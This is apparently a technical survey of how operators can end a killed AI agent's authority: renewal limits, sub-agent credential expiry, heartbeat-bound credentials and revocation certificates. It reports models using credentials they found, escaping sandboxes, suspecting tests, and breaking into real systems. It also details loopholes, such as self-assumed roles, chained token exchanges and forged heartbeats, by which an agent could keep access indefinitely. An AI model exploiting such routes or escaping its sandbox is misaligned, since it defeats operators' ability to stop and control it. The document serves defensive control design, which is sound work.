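| Model | Share of scenarios |
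|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

These figures cover credentials and files of any kind, so they don't measure how often a model would extend its own lease. They also aren't rates for ordinary work, because a model could solve most of the scenarios only by escaping the sandbox. For comparison, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that certain cases involving disabled checks made up fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored, and that these were attempts to finish the user's task. The two measures cover different behaviour, so the gap between them is only a rough guide.

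The improvement from 39% to 3.1% is large, but may not carry over fully to real use. Suspicion of being tested appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of earlier Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

In the tests, some models used a credential they came across when it helped with the task. Even 3.1% of 1,800 scenarios is about 56. If an agent finds the credential that its supervisor uses to approve renewals, it needs to use it only once to approve its own. That credential should not be on the agent's machine, even in a folder that the sandbox is supposed to block. An outside partner testing Mythos 5.1 saw it exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it, although Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

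### Limits on total lifetime

An agent can renew its authority only until a final expiry time. *Kerberos V5* (Neuman, 2005) describes renewable tickets with two expiry times, one for the current ticket and a final one that no renewal can pass. Before the current ticket expires, the client presents it to the issuer and receives a ticket with a later end time and a new session key. The issuer won't renew a ticket that has already expired, and after the final expiry time the client has to log in again.

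A client could instead fetch a series of separate short-lived tickets, but it would then need constant access to its long-term secret key. Neuman considers that riskier than holding a long-lived ticket. With a renewable ticket, a person or supervisor could log in once and give the agent the ticket but not the key.

An early design message in an archive at MIT sets out how long each renewed ticket lasts:

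new lifetime = min(old lifetime, requested lifetime, time left until the final date)

Suppose a ticket lasts 10 hours and its final date is seven days, or 168 hours, after login. If an agent renews at hour 162, it gets only six more hours, whatever it requests. Microsoft's *Maximum lifetime for user ticket renewal* also recommends a seven-day limit for Windows networks. The setting accepts values up to 99,999 days, or about 274 years. An administrator who enters 0 to forbid renewal would instead create tickets that never expire.

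An ordinary Vault token also has a maximum lifetime, which is 32 days by default. In an example from HashiCorp, a token lasts 30 minutes and has a 24-hour maximum, so its holder can keep renewing it until 24 hours after its creation. An agent can request an extension of a particular length, but HashiCorp describes the request as purely advisory, so the agent may get less time than it requested.

Vault recalculates a token's maximum lifetime from the current settings at each renewal. An operator who lowers the maximum can therefore shorten the life of tokens that agents already hold, but only from their next renewal. The operator can also give a token an explicit maximum that cannot be extended later. This limit applies even to periodic tokens, which can otherwise be renewed indefinitely.

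For short tasks, Vault's batch tokens are stricter still because nobody can renew them. But an operator can't revoke one directly. If an agent with a two-hour batch token dies after ten minutes, the token may stay valid for another 110 minutes.

OAuth lets each issuer decide how long refresh tokens last. Google's refresh tokens expire after six months without use, so an agent that uses its token every day never reaches that limit. Microsoft's last 90 days by default, and each use returns a replacement. For apps that run inside a web page, Microsoft's tokens last 24 hours and replacements keep the original end time, which works like the final date on a Kerberos ticket.

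Many issuers treat a second use of an old refresh token as a sign of theft, since it suggests that two programs have copies. This check is less useful after a hard kill, because the agent's leftover script may be the only program still using the token, which leaves the issuer no reuse to detect.

AWS limits each session obtained from another role's session to one hour. A session can assume its own role again if the role's trust policy, the list of who may assume it, allows that. A program with this permission can start a new session before the old one ends, and the one-hour limit doesn't stop it from doing this indefinitely. An operator who wants agents to stop after an hour can check the trust policy for this permission. According to AWS, the limit doesn't apply to programs that get their credentials from the rented machine they run on.

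When someone switches roles in the AWS web console, the new session can't outlast their original login. Someone ten hours into a 12-hour login who switches to a role with a five-hour maximum gets a role session of two hours. An agent's original deadline should carry over in the same way.

| Credential | Final date | How to start again |
|---|---|---|
| Kerberos renewable ticket | Yes, set in the ticket | Log in with the password or key |
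| Ordinary Vault token | Yes, 32 days by default | Log in again |
| Periodic Vault token | Only if the operator sets one | Log in again |
| OAuth refresh token | Depends on the issuer | Usually, the user approves the app again |
| AWS session from another session | No | Use any credential that may assume the role |

A final expiry date limits an agent only if the agent can't get a new credential by itself. HashiCorp advises a program whose token has reached its maximum lifetime to log in again and get a new one. That is sensible for a web server, but an agent that can do it has no limit on how long it keeps access. A person or a supervisor has to hold the password, key or base credential used to log in.

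### Renewal that depends on a fresh check

A supervisor that approves every request adds very little. The checks it makes before approving a request determine which kinds of misconduct it can stop.

In Kerberos, the issuer may check each ticket presented for renewal against a "hot-list" of stolen tickets and refuse to renew it if it is listed. Neuman also describes postdated tickets, for jobs that will run later. A postdated ticket is invalid until the client presents it to the issuer after its start time, and the issuer can refuse it if someone has reported it stolen in the meantime. In the running example, the dead agent left a job scheduled for 02:00. If the job had depended on a postdated ticket, the operator would have had twelve hours to report the ticket and block it.

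Both checks refuse only when somebody has reported a problem. A stricter rule requires current evidence that the agent should keep its authority. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, sets out a design of this kind. It runs in four steps:

1. The person or organisation responsible for the agent sets a ceiling on what it may ever do.
2. The system collects evidence about the agent, such as test results, and keeps only what is still valid and applies to present conditions.
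3. That evidence supports certain claims, for example that the agent trades safely in a calm market.
4. A policy turns the claims into the authority the agent has now, which can shrink or grow but never pass the ceiling.

In Shajari's example, an agent has permission to trade on its own because it did well in tests that assumed certain levels of volatility and liquidity. A severe market disruption makes those assumptions false. An ordinary lease would keep renewing, since the agent, its model and its credentials haven't changed. But the test evidence no longer applies, so the system may lower the agent's trading limits, require human approval or let it only make recommendations.

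Some agents can now rewrite their own prompts, memory and skills while they work. In Shajari's design, a changed agent doesn't automatically keep the authority that its earlier version earned. A supervisor could apply the same rule by comparing the agent's configuration at each renewal with the approved one.

If a supervisor checks only at renewal, an agent can keep its old authority for up to one term after conditions change. Shajari shortens this delay with an epoch number that rises whenever the agent's authority changes. Suppose the system approves and queues an order under epoch 41, and a cut to the agent's trading limit then starts epoch 42. The gateway in front of the broker rejects the order because its epoch number is out of date. The epoch number resembles a fencing number, which rises when a lock changes hands. To stop a dead agent's queued orders in the same way, the system would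 have to count the agent's death as a change in authority.

Shajari tested the design with scripted scenarios and a simulated broker, so the results show that the program follows its rules in one domain. Getting good evidence about the agent is harder, and Shajari acknowledges that writing a requirement into the system doesn't guarantee protection if nobody can reliably observe whether the agent meets it.

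The evidence also has to come from somewhere other than the agent. If a supervisor renews whenever the agent reports good progress, a misbehaving agent can in effect renew itself by sending good reports. Better evidence includes the logs of the services the agent uses, the results of tests the supervisor runs itself, and whether the task's owner still has the task open.

Even with good logs, people may not find misconduct in time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three of the cases on 30 July. The search missed a set of transcripts, and Anthropic didn't find the fourth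 case, which dated from January, until August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

A supervisor that renews a 15-minute token has only minutes to notice misconduct before each renewal. It could catch simple signs, such as a connection to an address outside the test, but it would keep renewing an agent whose misconduct took a long investigation to find.

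### When refusal does harm

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) points out that any means of stopping a system can fail because nobody uses it when they should, or because somebody uses it when they shouldn't. The emergency button on an escalator can fail in both ways. In February 2026, a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston, and riders passed for more than twenty minutes before an employee stopped it. He later died. Pressing the button without cause can also injure people, because the steps stop suddenly.

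Failure to stop AI systems seems to be common. Perez had two language models classify reports of harm from AI systems, and they found no stop in about 80% of 1,213 incidents. Where an agent could have been stopped but wasn't, the technical means to stop it were usually missing.

Outside renewal reverses the default, so the agent loses its authority if nobody acts. This helps with the more common failure in Perez's count, but it makes the opposite failure more likely, because a supervisor that crashes, loses its connection or misreads a log can cut off an agent that was doing nothing wrong.

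Refusing a renewal can be serious in the middle of a delicate operation. Suppose an agent has replaced the security certificates on 90 of 200 servers when the supervisor refuses to renew. The two groups of servers may now reject each other's connections, and the agent can no longer finish the job or undo it. A job like this needs an orderly stop, as does a process plant, Perez's example of a system that operators have to shut down in sequence.

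The supervisor can reduce the risk by deciding before the operation starts. The agent asks for a lease long enough to cover the whole replacement, and the supervisor makes its checks before any server changes. But an agent could misuse this by calling all its work delicate, so the operator should limit the length and number of these leases.

A supervisor that refuses a renewal also has options short of a complete cut-off. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists six other responses: pausing the agent, referring the decision to a person, narrowing the agent's permissions, changing its request, deferring it, and undoing what the agent has done. For the certificates, the supervisor could issue a ten-minute credential that permits only restoring the old ones. If it no longer trusts the agent, it could give that credential to a separate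 recovery program. Tallam's decision program takes only microseconds, but Tallam leaves a full test with live agents to later work.

Strict limits also give people a reason to move renewal closer to the agent. Spacelift, a company that runs infrastructure jobs for its customers, can obtain AWS credentials on its own side and pass them to a job. These sessions are limited to one hour, so longer jobs may fail. For these jobs, Spacelift's *Managing AWS credentials for long-running jobs* recommends having the worker, the machine that runs the job, assume the role itself. This solves the customer's problem, but if the job is an agent, it also puts the means of getting credentials on the agent's own machine.

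Having a person approve renewals has a different weakness. Most people would soon approve everything, so the agents would in effect be renewing for themselves. With a 15-minute term, each agent needs at least 96 approvals a day, and someone responsible for 20 agents around the clock would get at least 1,920 requests, or one every 45 seconds. Nearly all of them would deserve approval. A refusal would immediately interrupt somebody's work, while a careless approval would usually do no visible harm.

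Asking people less often would be better. A supervisor program could renew the 15-minute tokens automatically after its own checks, up to a limit of eight hours from the start. A person would then decide only whether an agent may continue past eight hours, which for 20 agents means 60 decisions a day. If nobody answered, the agent would stop at the limit. Because the limit is fixed from the start, the agent could avoid starting anything delicate shortly before it.

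## Sub-agents and derived credentials that outlive their parent

A final date on renewal limits one agent, but the agent may already have passed its authority to others. Suppose a coding agent starts 50 sub-agents to repair different parts of a program and gives each one a token. If an operator kills the parent agent, the sub-agents keep working because they are separate processes and may run on other machines.

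### How authority leaves the parent

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) single out orphaned sub-agents as one of two authorisation failures for an organisation that runs several agents. To prevent them, they propose recursive shutdown, in which a parent signals its children to stop when it stops. A hard kill defeats this because the parent never gets to send the signal. They also recommend a time limit on each agent's life and platform-wide caps on the number of sub-agents and their calls, all of which still work when the parent is dead.

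An operator can try to stop sub-agents directly, but the common protocols don't guarantee that they will stop. According to a comparison in *Airlock* (2026), A2A lets an operator cancel only one task at a time, and "success is not guaranteed". Under MCP, the program that receives a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work". Pausing can be incomplete too. Khan found that in five agent frameworks, a parallel branch could still act while another branch of the same run waited for a person's approval.

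*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes a standard way to trade one token for another, such as a narrower one for a different service. The trade is a one-time event that creates no tight link between the two tokens. The issuer may take the old token's expiry into account, but the standard doesn't require it, and revoking the old token doesn't generally revoke the new one. The issuer can also add a refresh token for a program that needs access after the original credential has ended.

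A leftover script could trade its one-hour token for a new one after 59 minutes, and keep doing so before each token expires. If the issuer ignores the old token's expiry time when it sets the new one, the script can renew its access indefinitely. If the issuer also doesn't check who is asking, anyone with a copied token can do the same.

### A child's expiry date

The simplest rule is that a child's credential may not expire later than its parent's. If the child asks for the date *e*_requested, it gets:

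*e*_child = min(*e*_requested, *e*_parent)

In 1988, Kerberos already prevented a derived ticket from outliving its parent. *InterSAGE* (2026), a protocol for agents from different organisations, applies the same rule to sub-agents. *AgentKernel* (2026) does too, and has a trusted program issue every child's credential, with fewer permissions than the parent's and a limit on the number of generations. A draft internet standard by Niyikiza (2026), *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, lets an agent make a narrower token for its child without contacting the issuer, but that token also cannot outlive the parent's.

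Under this rule, each token expires no later than the one it was derived from, so even a great-grandchild's token lapses by the expiry date of the first token in the chain.

Until that date, though, the derived credentials keep working even if the parent has died. In the running example, the killed agent's cloud token has 40 minutes left, so any sub-agent tokens made from it may also last another 40 minutes. *InterSAGE* and *AgentKernel* both let an operator end all the derived credentials early by revoking the parent's, but someone must first notice that the parent has died.

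How long a sub-agent can outlive its parent also depends on which of the parent's expiry times the issuer applies to the child's token. Suppose a parent has 15-minute tokens that a supervisor renews for up to eight hours. If the child's token expires with the parent's current token, the child has to get a new one from the parent several times an hour and loses access within 15 minutes of the parent's death. If the issuer uses the eight-hour limit instead, a child whose parent dies early could keep working for nearly eight hours.

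A verifier can also apply the rule at each request. In Tallam's design, an agent has a permission only while every member of its delegation chain holds an unexpired copy of it. A child therefore loses a permission when any ancestor's copy lapses, even if its own copy expires later. The verifier must be able to see the whole chain to check this.

### Copies and replacements

Inherited expiry limits how long a credential lasts but not how many agents can use it. If an agent copies itself and its token nine times, all ten agents lose access at the same moment, but until then they can do ten times as much. Killing one agent may not make their shared lease expire, because another can keep renewing it.

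Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, consider agents that rewrite their own code and produce successors. In their example, an agent is allowed to spend 100 units and run as one process. It produces two successors, each with harmless changes. If a checker approves each successor separately and gives it the original grant, together they can spend 200 units and run as two processes without either exceeding its own limit.

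The proposed solution is a ledger kept outside the agents. When an agent splits, the ledger divides what is left of its grant among the successors. When one agent replaces another, the ledger shuts out the old one and activates the new one in a single step. If these were two steps, a crash between them could leave both agents active, or neither.

Restoring an earlier version creates a new agent with a new number, even if the code is identical. The restored agent doesn't get back money that the earlier version spent, and the earlier version's grant stays retired. These rules would also cover an agent that somebody restores from a snapshot half an hour after an operator killed it.

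Zhu and Wang ran 32 test decisions through two versions of the system. All 64 results were as expected, with 28 requests allowed and 36 refused. The system also passed 16 tests in which it crashed partway through a change. These results show that the program follows its own rules, but the protection depends on every important action passing through a service that checks the ledger.

### Heartbeats from the parent

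A child's authority could end much sooner if it depended on recent proof that the parent was running. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, sets out a scheme that does this without any contact between the verifier and a central issuer:

1. The parent creates a key for the child and gives it a credential tied to the parent's own public key.
2. Every 10 seconds, the parent signs a heartbeat containing the number of the current 10-second interval and sends it to all its children.
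3. When a child calls a service, the service sends it a random challenge. The child signs the challenge together with its latest heartbeat.
4. The service, as verifier, checks that the heartbeat is no more than three intervals old, that the parent signed it, that the credential belongs to that parent, and that the child signed the challenge.

The verifier needs only a clock and a saved copy of the parent's public key. If the parent dies, no new heartbeats arrive, and the child's last one soon becomes too old. Deochake proves that the residual window is at most:

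W_max + Δh + ε

Here W_max is the greatest age the verifier accepts, Δh is the interval between heartbeats, and ε is the largest clock error. With values of 30, 10 and 1 seconds, the limit is 41 seconds.

The interval is part of the sum because a heartbeat contains an interval number instead of an exact time. Suppose the parent sends a heartbeat at 14:00:00 and the operator kills the parent immediately afterward. The verifier accepts that heartbeat for the rest of the heartbeat's interval and the next three, so until 14:00:40. A verifier whose clock is one second slow accepts it until 14:00:41. If the operator had killed the parent just before 14:00:10, when the next heartbeat was due, the window would have been only about 30 seconds.

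Suppose the agent in the running example gave a sub-agent a credential at 13:50, ten minutes before its own death:

| The sub-agent's credential | Lapses at |
|---|---|
| One-hour token from an exchange, with no cap | 14:50, or later if the sub-agent can exchange it again |
| Token capped at the parent's expiry date | 14:40 |
| Heartbeat-bound credential | 14:00:41 at the latest |

Deochake tested the scheme with five workers running on GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly small OpenAI model, and making continuous tool calls. After the parent died, workers with ordinary one-hour tokens made 175 more calls in the 44.7 seconds Deochake watched them, and their tokens were still valid for almost another hour. Workers with heartbeat-bound credentials made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and then none, within the test's 20-second limit.

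Both groups made about four calls a second while their credentials worked, so the heartbeats shortened the window without slowing the workers. At that rate, the ordinary tokens would have allowed roughly 14,000 calls over the full hour. Deochake describes the improvement as 90-fold by comparing a 40-second window with a one-hour token. The improvement over a five-minute credential is 7.5-fold.

A parent could get much the same limit by giving every child a new 40-second token every 10 seconds, but with heartbeats, one signed 168-byte message serves all the children. Deochake estimates that a parent with 1,000 children would send about 16 kilobytes a second. In five coding tasks, the extra checks added 0.71% to the running time.

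The check also doesn't depend on the child's cooperation. Deochake told one worker to ignore all authentication errors and carry on. The worker made 20 calls after the revocation when the only safeguard was a filter on the model's instructions and output. With heartbeats, it still tried 10 times, but the service refused every attempt.

However, every service has to make the check. In the OAuth version, a token can last 24 hours because the heartbeats are supposed to limit access sooner. A service that checks tokens only in the ordinary way would keep accepting a dead parent's sub-agents until their tokens expired.

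### Lost heartbeats and wrong clocks

A healthy child that misses too many heartbeats loses access just as an orphan does. Deochake simulated 100 children over 100 intervals and randomly dropped some of the heartbeats:

| Heartbeats lost | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 0.07% |
| 10% | 0.15% |
| 20% | 0.39% |
| 30% | 1.24% |

Deochake says the figures are low because a child has to miss four heartbeats in a row. But with 10% loss, the chance of that is only 0.01%, far below the 0.15% in the table. Some children probably missed their first heartbeat and had no earlier one to use. In a run of 100 intervals, that alone would cause about 0.11% of requests to be refused, and the combined rate from both causes is close to every figure in the table. If so, refusals would be even rarer in a longer run.

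Real networks often lose messages in bursts. If a fault cuts the parent off from all its children for more than about 40 seconds, the whole group stops. Deochake also simulated a network in which agents passed heartbeats to one another. When each agent forwarded them to three others, some agents were unreachable and about 11% of requests failed, regardless of the rate of message loss. No requests failed when each agent forwarded heartbeats to five others.

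At 10% loss, sending every heartbeat by two separate routes cuts refusals to 0.01% without lengthening the residual window. Giving children a supply of heartbeats in advance has the same effect on refusals, but they can still use that supply after their parent dies, so three extra heartbeats lengthen the 40-second window to 70 seconds. Deochake suggests replacing the parent's key to cancel unused heartbeats, but verifiers cut off from the network wouldn't learn of the change.

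In the clock tests, a verifier whose clock was 10 seconds slow extended the window from 40 seconds to 50, and one 30 seconds slow extended it to 70. All the results were within the stated limit. They changed in ten-second steps, so a 5-second lag seemed to have no effect, although under the rule it can add as much as five seconds. A fast clock shortens the window and may lock out healthy children.

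Where clocks are unreliable, Deochake proposes numbering the heartbeats. The verifier stores the last number it accepted and accepts only a slightly higher one. Deochake gives the same 30-second residual window for this scheme, but the rule doesn't limit the age of an unused heartbeat. As described, a child could save one and use it a day after its parent's death, provided the verifier had accepted nothing newer.

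### What heartbeats don't stop

A misbehaving parent can keep sending heartbeats, which keeps its children's credentials valid. Deochake assumes that a person or a monitoring program will notice the problem and stop the parent. If that takes an hour, shortening the residual window by a few seconds makes little difference.

Someone who steals the parent's signing key can produce heartbeats indefinitely, even after the parent is dead. Verifiers then need a message telling them to stop trusting the key, which the scheme was meant to avoid. Deochake recommends keeping the key in protected hardware that never releases it. This prevents copying, but a leftover program on the same machine might still be able to request signatures from the hardware.

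A child's key is less valuable to a thief. When Deochake copied one along with a recent heartbeat, the thief and the real child both had access while the parent ran, and both lost it 13.2 seconds after the parent stopped.

A parent is also supposed to be able to cut off one child by no longer sending it heartbeats. But all the children receive the same heartbeat, so a sibling could forward it to the child that was cut off. This is especially likely where agents forward heartbeats to one another by design.

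The printed verification steps also have a weakness, since they reject old heartbeats but not ones dated in the future. Deochake's scheme includes a signed stop message whose interval number is the largest that fits in 64 bits. A child that ignored the order to stop could present this message as a heartbeat, and it would never expire. The tested program does reject future heartbeats, so a developer who works from the printed steps should add that check.

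### Whether delays add up with depth

Suppose a root agent starts a coordinator, the coordinator starts a worker, and the operator kills the root. The printed steps check only the direct parent's heartbeat. The worker's parent, the coordinator, is still running, so the worker would keep its access.

There are two ways to fix this. The verifier can require a fresh heartbeat from every ancestor, which makes the whole family lapse within one window of the root's death. Or each agent can stop sending heartbeats once its own parent's heartbeat is too old. In that case the delays do add up, because each generation starts to lapse only after the one above it has lapsed. At *d* levels below the root, the limit becomes:

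*d* × (W_max + Δh + ε)

With Deochake's values, that is 41 seconds for the coordinator, 82 for the worker and 123 for a worker's child. A misbehaving coordinator might also fail to stop, which would leave the agents below it with no time limit.

Deochake's discussion of cost suggests the version that checks every ancestor, since the number of signatures to verify grows with depth. The main test is also consistent with that version. Deochake killed the root of a family of 49 agents, and all 48 others lost access within the 20-second limit. The slowest agent at each level took 16.0 seconds one and two levels below the root, and 15.4 seconds three levels below.

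A smaller test with three levels took 8.16 seconds against a stated limit of 8. Deochake counts this as a pass without explaining the extra 0.16 seconds. If the delays had added up, the grandchild could have kept its access for up to 16 seconds, so the excess is probably a delay in the program or in the measurement, but it is still a reason to leave some margin. All these tests ran on a single workstation, so they don't show how the scheme would behave across several data centres.

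### Workers with two sponsors

Cutting off all of a dead agent's descendants can be a mistake. Suppose a translation agent takes work from both a billing agent and a scheduling agent. If the billing agent dies, the translation agent should stop the billing agent's work but still be able to serve the scheduling agent.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, represent such arrangements as a graph, with an arrow from each sponsor to each agent it authorises. When somebody withdraws one authorisation, the agents that lose their authority are those that no trusted starting point can reach any more:

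agents to cut off = reach(*G*) − reach(*G* without the arrow)

Here reach(*G*) is the set of agents connected to a starting point by a chain of valid authorisations. Cutting off everything below the arrow could remove agents that have another sponsor. An organisation that cuts off only the agents in its own records may miss others, because the chain may continue into another organisation.

Liu, Yu and Jiang tested the rule on 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, and repeated each one 20 times. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had more than one sponsor. In 320 cases, cutting off everything below would have removed an agent that still had a valid sponsor. The rule kept the agent in all 320.

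Suppose the billing and scheduling agents both sponsor the translation agent, and a power cut kills them both. A program that handles each death separately may find the other sponsor still listed each time and leave the translation agent running. The program has to remove both sponsorship links before it checks which agents should keep running.

Leases do this automatically. If the billing agent's authorisation lasts until 14:40 and the scheduling agent's until 16:00, the translation agent loses all access at 16:00. If its work needs the approval of both sponsors, it has to stop at 14:40. The formula in *VERA* covers only the case where one sponsor is enough.

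### Proving that the authority has ended

After killing an agent, an operator may want to be sure that nothing can still happen on its authority. Zhu and Wang address this problem in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026). Their example of the queued message and the reservation showed that a process exit and an expired token don't guarantee it.

Checking every service separately isn't enough either. One service may report that it has nothing left to send, then send a message that reaches a second service just after the second has reported receiving nothing. Both reports were true at the time, but there was still work on its way.

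Zhu and Wang propose a procedure that ends with a certificate:

1. The issuer retires the dead agent's grant in a permanent record, so that nobody can create new authority from it.
2. Every service that could act on the grant installs a fence and refuses any later request that depends on it.
3. Each service reports what it accepted before its fence, along with every message it sent or received.
4. A coordinator matches each message with a final receipt and combines the reports.

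If one of a shared worker's two sponsors dies, the worker can continue under the other only after an explicit switch. The system makes a new authorisation decision for exactly the same remaining work and records the second sponsor's current grant in place of the first sponsor's. Without this check, a worker could finish the dead agent's task because the second sponsor had authorised it to do something else. If the work needed both sponsors, the worker can't switch.

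The coordinator returns one of three results. "Quiescent" means the retired grant can't cause any new action at the listed services. "Not quiescent" means the coordinator has found something still open, such as a message in transit. It returns "indeterminate" when evidence is missing or contradictory.

Some answers have to be indeterminate because a remote service that is about to act may look exactly like one that isn't. This happens when the service offers no reliable way to ask about pending work, block it or put a time limit on it. The procedure never waits for a while and then assumes success, because that assumption would sometimes be wrong.

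Zhu and Wang tested a program that follows these rules on 17 cases:

| Situation | Cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | The late action went through after the worker had acknowledged the cancellation |
| Grant retired, but no fence | 1 | The late action went through: not quiescent |
| Grant retired and fence installed | 2 | The service refused the late action: quiescent |
| Restart, or a process with out-of-date information | 2 | The service refused the late action: quiescent |
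| Worker switched to a second sponsor | 1 | The work continued: quiescent for the first sponsor |
| Two actions accepted before the fence | 1 | Receipts accounted for both: quiescent |
| Unfinished work, or a message in transit | 2 | Not quiescent |
| Service that couldn't be checked, or a missing fence | 2 | Indeterminate |
| Repeated requests for a certificate | 1 | An exact repeat got the same certificate, and conflicting requests failed |
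| Only one of two required sponsors | 1 | Refused |
| Unregistered message in a report | 1 | Refused |
| Attempt to reopen a completed message | 1 | Refused |

All 17 outcomes matched what Zhu and Wang had specified in advance. A separately written checker confirmed these outcomes and rejected 44 records that Zhu and Wang had deliberately altered.

In the five cases in the first three rows of the table, the worker had scheduled the action before anybody intervened, and it acknowledged the cancellation before it sent the action. Even after the grant was retired, only the fence at the receiving service stopped the action.

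The tests simulated actions as entries in a local record, without outside services, real credentials or payments. The results therefore show that the rules work together as intended, but not that any cloud provider can supply the necessary reports. The proof behind the certificate also assumes that the list of services is complete, so the certificate doesn't cover any unlisted service the dead agent used.

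In the running example, the agent's API key for a third company's service is valid until midnight. If that company offers no way to block the key or list its pending work, the answer at 14:05 has to be indeterminate. Under Zhu and Wang's rules, the operator can count the service as closed shortly after midnight only if the service enforces the expiry with a trustworthy clock and a known margin of error, and nothing derived from the key outlasts it. If the key could have created another key with no end date, the midnight expiry doesn't establish that the service is closed.
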